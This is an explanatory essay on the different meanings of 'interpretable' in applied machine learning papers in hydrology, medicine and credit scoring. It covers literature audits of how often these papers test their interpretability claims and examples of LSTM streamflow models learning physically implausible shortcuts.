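# What applied machine learning papers mean when they claim a model is interpretable

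## Five things the word "interpretable" can mean

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand a model or its predictions. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Hydrologists, clinicians and credit analysts often call their predictive models interpretable and offer this as a reason to rely on them. One author means that the inputs are familiar clinical measurements, and another means that the whole formula fits on an index card. A third means that a second program has ranked the inputs to a model with thousands of branches. A model can have any one of these properties without the others, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

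### Three prediction tasks

Three kinds of prediction are typical of the applied literature. A hydrologist predicts how much water will pass a river gauge each day from records of rain, temperature and other weather over the land upstream. A physician predicts which patients are likely to get worse. *Machine learning prediction model for respiratory failure in patients with asthma* does this from five routine laboratory values. A lender predicts who will fail to repay. *Interpretable Credit Default Prediction with Ensemble Learning and SHAP* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 307,511 loan applicants, with 122 facts about each, such as income, occupation and family structure, and a label of 1 for those who defaulted and 0 for the rest.

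A model is a fixed function that turns inputs, the facts it is given, into a prediction. The prediction also depends on internal numbers called parameters, which training sets using past cases. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use roughly this definition in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, and point out that Newton's law of gravity also fits it, with a single parameter. In their view, a neural network differs from Newton's law only in size.

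The standard deep learning model for streamflow, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), is much larger. Its memory cells hold information over long periods, and its gates control the flow of information. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) explains that this design suits slow processes such as the build-up and melting of snow. The streamflow network in *The data synergy effects of time-series deep learning models in hydrology* (2021) takes in 365 days of data at a time and has a memory layer of 256 units. A layer of that size has roughly 525,000 parameters. Training went through the data 500 times, adjusting the parameters to reduce the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between observed and predicted flow, without regard to whether a person could follow the result.

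### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine learning literature and concluded that "interpretable" stood for several ideas, some of them conflicting. He sorted them into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model, whether or not they know how it works.

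Lipton then divided transparency into three kinds. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if someone could explain in words what each input, parameter and calculation means. For example, a branch in a decision tree might pick out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model settles on a unique solution, but when he wrote, nobody could give such a guarantee for deep networks.

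No type of model guarantees any of these properties. Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because any of them can grow too large for a person to hold in mind. In a recent medical example, *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, Zhou, Luo and Du (2026) detect a thickening of the heart muscle from electrocardiograms and describe their tree-based models as interpretable. Their best model is XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It has 300 trees, each up to six questions deep. Working out one patient's prediction by hand would mean answering up to 1,800 questions and adding 300 numbers, and the full model can have as many as 19,200 end points. A person can read any single tree, but that does very little to explain the whole model.

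A weakness of decomposability is that even a weight with an obvious meaning can change meaning when somebody adds another input. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Post hoc explanations include written justifications, pictures of what a network responds to, and lists of similar past cases. Lipton remarked that people are interpretable only in this sense, because they give reasons afterwards that may have little to do with what went on in their heads. He also described a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, produced the commentary. The commentary could sound right without describing how the first model chose.

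Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguished more sharply between interpretable models and explained ones. She calls a model *interpretable* if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in the field, such as a risk that can only go up as some input goes up. To *explain* a black box is to build a separate model that imitates it. She prefers interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, mainly because explanations can be unfaithful, meaning they don't match what the original model does. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and doesn't use race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could match most of the model's outputs with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, which is not how the model makes its predictions.

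Others have adopted Rudin's vocabulary. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) treats interpretability as a built-in property and explainability as a set of methods for models that lack it. Gambhir and colleagues use the terms differently. For them, interpretability is about a model's structure, and explainability also requires connecting that structure to what scientists already know. They conclude that a model generally can't be explainable without being at least somewhat interpretable. In Rudin's terms, explainable models ordinarily aren't interpretable, because they are black boxes with a separate explanation method added. So "explainable" in an abstract may be a weaker or a stronger claim than "interpretable", depending on which definitions the paper follows.

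### The five senses

Two categories are too few for sorting the claims in applied papers. Five do better.

*Readable inputs* are input variables with an established meaning in the field, such as rainfall, creatinine or credit utilisation. Zhou and colleagues claim this for the 782 measurements in their main data set, which they say "mirror the parameters cardiologists assess during manual ECG interpretation". Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are only as interpretable as their inputs, since even a simple regression is baffling if nobody knows what its variables are. By this argument readable inputs are necessary, but they aren't enough, because the same 782 measurements go into the 300 trees.

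*Readable form* means that a person can follow the model's whole calculation, as with a short points score, a small decision tree or a sum of one-variable curves. *Visualizing risk modification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* compares logistic regression with machine learning and says that logistic regression "has higher interpretability and lower accuracy". Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. A claim of readable form should specify the model's size. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) show a loan-default model that is a single equation, with 42 inputs each raised to its own power and all multiplied together. "Nothing in it is hidden," they write, but it is still too cumbersome to inspect. They cut it down to a rule with seven inputs.

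*Feature attribution* is a post hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. SHAP, the most used family of methods, calculates these shares with a rule from game theory. Yang and colleagues ran it on their loan model, found that credit scores from outside sources dominated, and wrote that this "helps to improve the model's interpretability and practical application value". SHAP gave them more information about the model but left the model itself unchanged. Papers that introduce a new kind of model can also use "interpretable" in this sense. *KACDP* (2024), subtitled "A Highly Interpretable Credit Default Prediction Model", introduces an unusual network architecture but demonstrates the model's interpretability with plots and importance scores, such as 1.3468 for credit card utilisation and 0.1967 for the number of dependants.

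A *named internal state* is a quantity inside a model that researchers identify with a real quantity. Claims of this kind are common in hydrology, where many researchers build hybrid models that join neural networks to equations for the movement of water. *Leveraging Exogenous Signals for Hydrology Time Series Forecasting* (2025) says such models "generate interpretable states (e.g., soil moisture, evapotranspiration, baseflow)". But researchers have to assign the names. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) describes a network with three paths by which water reaches the river, one slow, one moderate and one quick, and says these "can be loosely interpreted" as groundwater, water moving sideways through the soil, and surface flow. The word "loosely" is appropriate because the labels are guesses that a measurement could prove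 wrong.

*Mechanistic understanding* is knowing how a model computes its output well enough to change part of the computation and predict the effect. Zhou and colleagues use this sense when they say they used SHAP "to provide mechanistic insights into model predictions". SHAP assigns each input a share of the prediction but doesn't show the steps in between, so it is evidence for the third sense of "interpretable", not this fifth one. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) gets closer. It identifies a memory cell in an LSTM that rose and fell with the snowpack, traces which inputs drove it, and concludes that what the network had learned "matches our comprehension of a real-world environmental system". This is decent evidence about what the cell tracks, but mechanistic understanding would also require knowing how altering the cell changes the predicted flow.

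These senses can't be ordered so that each includes the one before. For example, an LSTM that runs on rainfall and temperature has readable inputs but nothing like a readable form. The reverse is true of a five-line points score built on anonymous codes.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation matches what experts already believe. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness because both leave the reader satisfied. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) combines the two in a single score for healthcare models. One component measures plausibility and rises when the inputs that the model marks as important are the ones clinicians would expect. For iron deficiency, a model counts as more interpretable if it puts haemoglobin and ferritin, a protein that stores iron, at the top. Another component measures faithfulness,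 which is how accurately patient-level explanations represent the model's actual behaviour. A model that relies on the wrong inputs would still do well on the first component if its explanations showed the expected ones, and a hospital would want to catch such a model. Lipton had warned that anyone who tunes explanations to please their audience may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations".

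The opposite case turns up in lending. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) examines an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up one curve per input plus some terms for pairs of inputs, all of which a person can plot and look at. The plot for loan amount and income suggested that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than low earners with large ones. The separate curves for the two inputs looked perfectly sensible. Here the pattern was faithful, since it was part of the model, and it was implausible. The authors took it as an argument for cutting the number of inputs. One could equally say that the readable form had done its job by exposing something worth investigating. (A pair term in such a model is also only a correction to the two single curves, so the total prediction for a high earner with a small loan may have been reasonable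 all along.)

Neither quality guarantees that the model is right about the world. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, compared two flood forecasters of similar accuracy on a simulated drainage network. When the researchers added rain, one forecaster often predicted a lower peak where the simulated peak rose. A faithful explanation of those predictions would accurately describe how the forecaster reached a wrong answer.

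### Understood by whom, for what, and how anyone knows

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable when it can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". This definition is hard to apply mainly because people differ in what they can understand. A clinician at the bedside has a lot of background knowledge but little time, while a scientist may have days. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that an expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts over a smaller, more opaque one. Lumadjeng and colleagues found some evidence that the audience matters when they showed their simplified loan rules to finance professionals and AI researchers. Simplifying made the rules seem easier to read, but which version people preferred depended on their profession.

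The purpose of an explanation matters as much as its audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that nobody minds when software sorts letters by postal code without giving explanations. They argue that interpretability is needed when the people who set up the problem could not write down everything they cared about, such as every way a system might fail or what would count as fair treatment. The kind of understanding needed depends on what they left out. A rejected applicant wants the reasons for one decision, while an auditor looking for discrimination wants the pattern across all decisions.

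For evidence, they distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded*: real users do the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses with the model's help.
- *Human-grounded*: people, who may be laypeople, do a simplified task. Given an explanation and an input, can they say what the model will output? Can they say what would have to change for it to output something else?
- *Functionally-grounded*: nobody takes part. The researcher measures a stand-in such as the number of inputs or the depth of a tree.

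The stand-ins require few resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the stand-ins reflect understanding of the model. As a general rule, they say the evaluation should match the claim.

A complete claim about a loan model, with invented numbers, might be that a loan officer can work out a seven-input rule's decision on any application within a minute, in order to tell a refused applicant the reason, and that 28 of 30 officers did so correctly in a trial. Yang and colleagues' claim leaves out most of these details. They mention financial institutions as the beneficiaries but report no test in which a loan officer used the ranking.

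### Attempts at a formal definition

Several recent papers have tried to replace all this with mathematics. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a criterion they call inference equivariance. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every possible input *x*,

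τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)).

In the loan case, a user can predict whether a borrower will default in two ways. They can run the model and translate its output, "1", into "will default", or they can translate the inputs into "high utilisation, short employment" and reason from that description without the model. The user understands the model if both methods always give the same answer, and the model is partly interpretable if they agree on only some inputs. Interpretability therefore comes in degrees.

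The definition is neat and makes the dependence on the user explicit, but it is also very broad. The paper accepts that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. The equation compares only conclusions, so a user can satisfy it by reaching the model's answer through different reasoning. This makes it a better account of predicting a model than of knowing its mechanism. Nobody can check the definition directly, because the number of cases doubles with every yes-or-no input, and 100 inputs give about 10^30 cases. (The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is about fifty orders of magnitude smaller, but still too many cases to check.) The paper proposes routing the prediction through a small set of concepts that the model and user share, and checking those instead. It also calls its definition "not universal".

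The same lead author returned to the problem in June 2026. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) write that the formal conditions for interpretability remain "an open question", and they offer three premises for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time: each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user; the concepts must fully determine the output; and the model must combine concepts only in ways the user can manage, which rules out a condition with a thousand clauses. They say that other premises would give other theories, much as changing Euclid's postulates gives other geometries. This provides a method for writing definitions but doesn't settle which premises a cardiologist or a bank regulator should choose.

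Researchers also disagree about whether the meaning of the inputs matters. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes it a main requirement that the inputs a model uses for its decisions be interpretable themselves. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability in a way that requires no domain knowledge, so Newton's law is equally interpretable whether or not its constant has the right value. A short formula over anonymous codes therefore meets their definition but not the 2025 paper's requirement. They write that whether their definitions are good "remains an open question in the field".

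## How often papers test the claim

People can check whether a paper tests its claim of interpretability even if they disagree about what "interpretable" means. Several teams have done this by collecting the papers that fit a search rule, reading them, and counting how many report a test. The shares range from under 1% to over half, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as a test.

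### Counts across all fields

The lowest figure, 0.7%, comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers. The search found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Of these, 253 also had a phrase about testing with people, such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The team read these 253 papers, and three people scored each one. They found that 128 had a human study of the explanations, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The 0.7% is the 128 papers as a share of all 18,254.

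Some of the 109 papers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others used data from people to train the system, or compared its output with human labels, but had nobody judge the explanations. The 128 human studies were often weak. Thirteen papers don't report how many people took part. Many studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

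The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The filter looked for "human", "user" or a close variant followed by a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list omits "user study", the usual name for this kind of research, and "reader study", the radiologists' term. A paper could also include a small study without mentioning it in the abstract. The other 18,001 papers were all counted as having no human study, although nobody read them. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would only bring the rate to 7%, but they also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five of 300 conference papers included an evaluation with users.

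A sturdier result from the same data is that 109 of the 237 on-topic papers, or 46%, had a phrase like "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract and no human study in the paper. Here somebody did read every paper in the denominator. (A few of the authors may have meant feedback that the system learns from, which isn't a promise to test anything.)

In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) looked for papers that apply a model to a practical problem, call the model explainable or interpretable, and support that claim with a post hoc method. They searched Scopus for application papers from 2016 to 2022 that cited either SHAP or LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's predictions on similar inputs. The search found 487 papers, of which 286 were open access. After reading those, they kept 187. Of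 these, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanation method at all.

They defined evaluation broadly, counting any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations, including a case study. Of the 187 papers, 49 proposed a new explanation method, and 16 of those evaluated it. The other 138 ran existing SHAP or LIME software, as a credit analyst might on a finished loan model. Only 19 of these, about 14%, evaluated the explanations.

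For applied machine learning, Mainali and Weber's 81% is a much better guide than the 0.7%, because they read the full text of every paper they counted and selected papers that made the claim. However, their open-access rule removed 201 papers that might have differed from the rest, and one author did the manual review.

### Counts in medicine

Medical researchers have reviewed papers in their own specialties. The earliest of these reviews, *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2021), screened 2,508 records from 2012 to July 2021 and kept 68 studies that aimed to make image analysis transparent. Three of the 68 evaluated the result with end users. None reported research into users' needs before building the model, and only 30 identified the end users. Clinicians and engineers were both authors on 33 of the papers, but a clinician who helped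 build a system is a poor substitute for one using it for the first time.

Two 2026 reviews of models that predict patient outcomes report very different figures. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) examined 169 studies of kidney disease models and found that 16 reported an explicit method for making the model understandable. Seven of the 16 used SHAP, and two of those seven also used LIME. None of the 16 had clinicians thoroughly validate the explanations. Two other studies compared a model's performance with that of clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explanation method.

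*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care. Sixty-four (85%) reported some form of explainability, compared with 9% of the kidney studies. Only 27 of the sepsis studies, less than half the number that reported explainability, tested the model on an independent outside group of patients, and three evaluated it prospectively, on patients followed forward in time.

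The figure of 64 counts explanations whether or not anyone tested them. Mazza and colleagues describe most of them as rankings of inputs for the model as a whole, produced after training. Few studies connected the ranking to a treatment decision, a risk threshold or anything a clinician did.

The choice of model probably explains part of the gap between 9% and 85%. Boosted trees such as XGBoost, which work easily with SHAP, were the main model in 44 of the 75 sepsis studies and appeared in 52 of the 169 kidney studies. The reviewers' coding also matters, because they counted a study only if it reported an explicit approach to explainability. Thirty-four kidney studies used logistic regression and 24 used decision trees, often alongside other models. Some authors would call these two types of model interpretable as they stand, so a study without an explainability method may still have a readable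 model.

These rates vary so much within medicine that it would be rash to apply any of them to hydrology or finance. The specialty reviews are all medical. Suh's team and Mainali and Weber searched across all fields, so their samples may well include hydrology and finance papers, but neither team breaks down its totals by field. A separate count is needed to find how often papers in those two fields test their claims.

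### Conference papers and practitioners

The people who invent explanation methods mostly publish at machine learning conferences, where practices differ from those of clinical journals. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers on explainability from three such conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study.

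The researchers checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, about one check for each of the 20 questions, and agreed with it on 88%. The error rate of around 12% is as large as the share of papers with user studies, so that share can't be stated much more precisely than "roughly one in ten". The 56% reflects only what papers claimed, because the language model did not judge whether the faithfulness tests were any good.

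Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Twenty-four had used feature attribution. Fifteen checked the explanations against expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately.

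Those answers aren't necessarily in conflict. A rough explanation can help someone find errors in a data set because they can check the data themselves. A doctor reading an explanation of one patient's risk usually has no similar way to check it. The survey's 34 respondents are too few to represent a profession, but their answers are valuable because they came directly from users, whereas the literature audits rely on inferences about what authors were thinking.

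### What counts as a test

Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, sorted 213 heart studies by the kind of evaluation each had used. In the abstract they report that 43% did no evaluation of the explanations, 37% compared them with published findings, 11% asked clinicians and 11% used a statistical check. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because eight studies used two kinds.)

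Comparison with published findings is a very weak test, because it measures plausibility and the author chooses which publications to compare with. Salih and colleagues warn that researchers may pick only the findings that agree with their results. This concern has some support, since only one study in the whole collection had explanations that contradicted earlier findings. It's more likely that the comparison is hard to fail, or that authors tend not to publish the failures, than that heart models rely on the right inputs almost every time.

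At most 50 of the 213 studies, or fewer than one in four, tested their explanations, not counting comparisons with the literature. Clinicians reviewed the explanations in 23 studies, but 11 of these do not report how many clinicians took part, and four relied on only one.

Validation appears more common in cancer imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) found that 193 of 371 studies (52%) reported some validation of their explanations, but it excluded papers that mentioned explainability only superficially, which raises the rate. The most common form of validation, used in 104 studies, was the opinion of experts or users. Only ten studies relied on quantitative measures, and most of those measures assessed the model's predictions instead of the explanations.

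In another review of cancer research, Mohamed and colleagues found that 87% of 69 studies lacked rigorous assessment of their explanations, according to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*. The word "rigorous" could account for most of the difference between the two reviews. In the same set of papers, half could easily have validated their explanations somehow while only about one in eight did it rigorously.

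Put side by side, the audits show how far the answer depends on the question.

| Audit | Papers | What counted as a test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254, all fields | A human study, if the title or abstract used certain phrases | 0.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 68, medical imaging | Evaluation with end users | 4% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617, machine learning conferences | A user study | 11% |
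| Mainali and Weber | 187, applied papers using post hoc methods | Any experiment on the explanations | 19% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371, cancer imaging | Any reported validation, including expert opinion | 52% |
| Salih and colleagues | 213, cardiology | Any evaluation, including agreement with published findings | 57% |

The samples also differ, so the definitions can't fully explain the differences in rates. But the pattern is fairly clear. The share of papers that test the claim exceeds one half only when agreement with experts or with earlier papers counts as a test.

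Medical authors also seem to favour a different test from machine learning authors. They mostly ask whether an explanation makes sense to a doctor. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies, and in 28 of them clinicians or other experts had looked at the explanations. Eight studies used quantitative evaluation, but none of it met the review's definition of a formal faithfulness test. At the machine learning conferences, claims of faithfulness tests are about five times as common as user studies.

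Audits that look only for human studies can miss valid tests, because some claims of interpretability aren't about people. A hydrologist who says that a memory cell in an LSTM tracks the snowpack needs to compare the cell with snow records, and asking 20 other hydrologists for their impressions would add very little. Suh's team would give a zero to a paper that made only that comparison. Human studies also can't test faithfulness, because readers can't see whether an explanation matches the model. Someone has to change the inputs or the model and measure what happens.

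Other claims are about people. If a paper claims that a nurse can work out a points score by hand, or that a ranking of inputs will help a loan officer, the claim should be tested with nurses or loan officers. Clinical papers often make such claims, so the scarcity of human studies is a more serious weakness in them than in a hydrology paper about snow.

However, the objection doesn't excuse most applied papers. Mainali and Weber would have accepted a purely computational test, but four in five papers still had none.

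### The standard SHAP paragraph

In a typical clinical prediction paper today, the authors train several algorithms on patient records, keep the most accurate one, run SHAP on it and list the inputs with the largest SHAP values. They state in a short paragraph of the methods section that SHAP comes from game theory and makes the model easier to understand.

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Falls*, used the records of 1,026 older patients at one Chinese hospital to compare seven algorithms. They chose a boosted-tree model, applied SHAP and concluded that "The SHAP method enhanced its integration into clinical workflows." A study of old records can't show that. Testing it would require putting the model on a ward, preferably with SHAP for some nurses and without it for others.

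Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an explainable machine learning model using body composition*, tried eight algorithms for predicting which patients starting dialysis would die of cardiovascular disease. They write that "Model interpretability was evaluated using Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)". But SHAP produces the explanations that need testing and doesn't measure how good they are.

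Both teams held back patients to check the predictions, compared predicted risks with actual outcomes, and estimated whether acting on the model would do more good than harm. Wang and colleagues also tested their model on 406 patients from a fourth hospital. Neither team's methods section describes comparable tests of the SHAP values.

The sepsis review is better evidence of how widespread the convention is than two papers, which can only illustrate it. In the review, 64 of the 75 studies included explanations, and SHAP was the most frequent method.

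### Why untested claims persist

The best-documented cause is convenience. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their 34 respondents why they had picked an explanation method, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research behind the method. Much of that ease comes from free software. Salih and colleagues attribute the popularity of SHAP and LIME in cardiology partly to public packages in several programming languages, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging* gives the same explanation for the use of image-overlay methods in 28 studies. Both explanations are reviewers' inferences, but they fit what the respondents said.

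A second obstacle in the survey is that explanations are harder to test than to produce. Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. No standard test comes with the software, and Mainali and Weber note that researchers have not settled on a common measure. Studies with people also take time and money. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, from anecdotal evidence, that this deters machine learning researchers, and Chen and colleagues note that clinicians are hard to get hold of.

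The role of journals is much less certain. Some reviewers of the literature clearly expect papers to include an explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explainability methods in 18.8% of its studies and treats the low figure as a methodological gap. Mazza and colleagues included explainability as an item when scoring how completely sepsis papers reported their work. Under criteria like these, a paper gets credit for a SHAP paragraph whether or not anyone has tested the SHAP values. Editors and referees may apply the same standard when deciding what to publish, but that is a guess. Confirming it would require referee reports or journals' instructions to authors, which the audits did not count.

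It is probably also true, though no audit measured it, that an untested claim of interpretability costs its author nothing.

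## Inputs that experts recognise

A paper needs no experiment to claim readable inputs, because a list of variables is enough to prove it. The trouble starts when its authors treat the list as evidence about the model. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Every input has a meaning that experts in the field already know.
2. The model uses nothing except these inputs.
3. So experts understand how the model reasons.

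The two premises are often true. A streamflow network that uses rain, temperature and sunshine satisfies both, and so does Zhou and colleagues' heart model with its 782 ECG measurements. But the conclusion also needs the premise that only sound ways of combining those inputs lead to accurate predictions. If some unsound ways work just as well on past data, an expert who knows only the inputs can't tell whether the model combines them soundly.

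An input's name describes the measurement, but not how the model uses it. A model can use temperature as temperature, or as a stand-in for sunshine or the time of year. An input that predicts well because it correlates with something else is a *proxy*. In *shortcut learning*, the model learns an easy correlation of this kind instead of the relationship its builders intended. Both can happen with inputs that any expert would recognise.

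### The same inputs, used differently

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, fitted two simple water-balance models to the same daily runoff record. One accounts for all its water, while the other, deliberately broken, sends 15% of its water into a sink that never appears in its outputs. Hydrologists usually score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The sound model scored 0.97 and the leaky one 0.93, both above the 0.75 threshold for "very good" in a widely cited guideline.

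More data of the same kind would help less than one might expect. Li and colleagues consider six quantities that affect a river, such as rainfall, temperature and the water stored in the soil, and divide each into ten bands, which gives a million combinations. Forty years of daily records contain 14,610 days, so they cover at most 1.5% of the combinations. Two models can agree on nearly all of those days and still disagree about the combinations missing from the records.

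Even a single network can behave differently at different points in training, though its inputs stay the same. Li and colleagues tested five copies of a network that conserves water by design, each saved at a different point in training. An early copy failed two of their physical tests and a much later one failed six. In the later copy, a storm on a wet catchment (the land that drains to a gauge) produced 2.3 mm less runoff than the same storm on a dry one, when it should have produced more.

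### Pulses of rain and warmth

*Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether accurate streamflow networks use familiar inputs in sensible ways. They use *functional realism* to mean how far a model's internal workings agree with mechanisms that hydrologists could defend. They studied it with impulse responses, which are the changes in output that follow a brief change in one input.

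Kirchner (2024), in *Characterizing nonlinear, nonstationary, and heterogeneous hydrologic behavior using ensemble rainfall–runoff analysis (ERRA)*, describes the basic way to get a response out of a model, which he calls effect tracking. One runs the model with and without an event and compares the two. Applied to an LSTM, with invented numbers, the procedure would be:

1. Run the trained network on a weather record and save the flow it predicts for each day.
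2. Change one input on one day, say by adding 10 mm of rain or making the day 5 °C warmer, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the network again. Its parameters are the same as before, so any difference in the predicted flow comes from the altered day.
4. Subtract the first series of flows from the second and divide by the size of the pulse. This gives the extra flow per unit of input on the same day, one day later, two days later and so on.
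5. Repeat with other dates and other sizes of pulse.

The repetition matters because a storm's effect depends on the rain before and after it. Kirchner shows this by running ten identical 200 mm storms through a simple model with two water stores. Storms that arrived when the catchment was already wet had larger immediate effects, and the effect of the eighth storm peaked during the ninth.

Bayati and colleagues obtained curves of this kind for three inputs to an LSTM: rain, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (PET). PET is the amount of water that would evaporate from the ground and plants if the supply never ran out. The curves can vary with the size of the pulse, the delay and the date. They applied the method to 672 North American catchments where the LSTM had predicted flow well.

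In a rain-fed catchment, a warm spell without rain should lower the flow or leave it about the same, because warmth only dries the ground. But the network's predicted flow rose in over 70% of the rain-dominated catchments. In its predictions, water also reached the river faster. In snow-dominated catchments, the network frequently treated potential evapotranspiration (PET) as a driver of snowmelt. This shortcut predicts well because the warm, bright weather that raises PET also melts snow, but it is physically backwards because evaporation removes water.

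Rain-dominated catchments can still get some snow, though. In some of these catchments, a warm winter day could release a little real meltwater, which might account for part of the 70% but wouldn't explain the PET result.

Bayati and colleagues suggest four causes. The first is seasonal confounding, in which inputs rise and fall together over the year and are hard for a network to tell apart. The second is training on different kinds of catchment together. A network trained on both snowy and rainy places may learn that warmth brings meltwater and then apply that rule where there is no snow. The other two are simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules over more complex ones, and drivers of streamflow that are missing from the inputs. To address these causes, they propose changing how the network receives its inputs, accounting for catchment type during training, and adjusting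 the model where it goes wrong. The remedies are plausible, but each cause is still a hypothesis. One could test a cause by removing it, retraining the network and checking whether the odd responses disappear.

### Comparing the responses with real rivers

Bayati and colleagues judged the network against mechanisms that hydrologists find defensible. That standard could itself be mistaken, and it would be better to have the responses of real rivers. Nobody can rerun a river without last week's storm, though, so the response has to come from records. Kirchner's 2024 method starts from the equation

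Q<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> RRD<sub>k</sub> P<sub>j−k</sub> Δt

Here Q<sub>j</sub> is the flow at time step *j*, P<sub>j−k</sub> is the rain that fell *k* steps earlier, and Δt is the length of a step. RRD<sub>k</sub>, the runoff response, is the effect of a unit of rain on the flow *k* steps later. With daily steps, today's flow is a sum of contributions from today's rain, yesterday's rain and so on. A regression over the whole record finds the responses that fit best. The total response doesn't have to equal the rain that fell, because some rain evaporates. Fuller versions of the method let the response vary with the intensity of the rain and the wetness of the ground.

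*Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2026) proposes extracting such curves from an LSTM's predictions and from the measured flow of the same river, then comparing them. If the LSTM gets the right flow for roughly the right reasons, the two should match. The abstract outlines the comparison but gives no results, so it neither supports nor contradicts Bayati's findings. The comparison is also about responses to rain, and a similar check on temperature would probably be harder, because warm days in the record also tend to be sunny and a regression would struggle to separate the effects of warmth and sunshine.

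### Four degrees of warming

Another experiment concerns the link between temperature and sunshine. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) asked how streamflow would change if past weather were repeated but 4 °C warmer. They trained an LSTM on watersheds around the Great Lakes. Nine of its 39 inputs were weather series such as rain, temperature and PET, and the rest were fixed properties of the land such as soil and slope.

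The LSTM performed very well by the usual standard. Its median Kling–Gupta efficiency, another score on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.71 on watersheds outside the training set. Three conventional models, which used equations for soil, snow and evaporation, with settings borrowed from a neighbouring watershed, scored 0.54 to 0.58.

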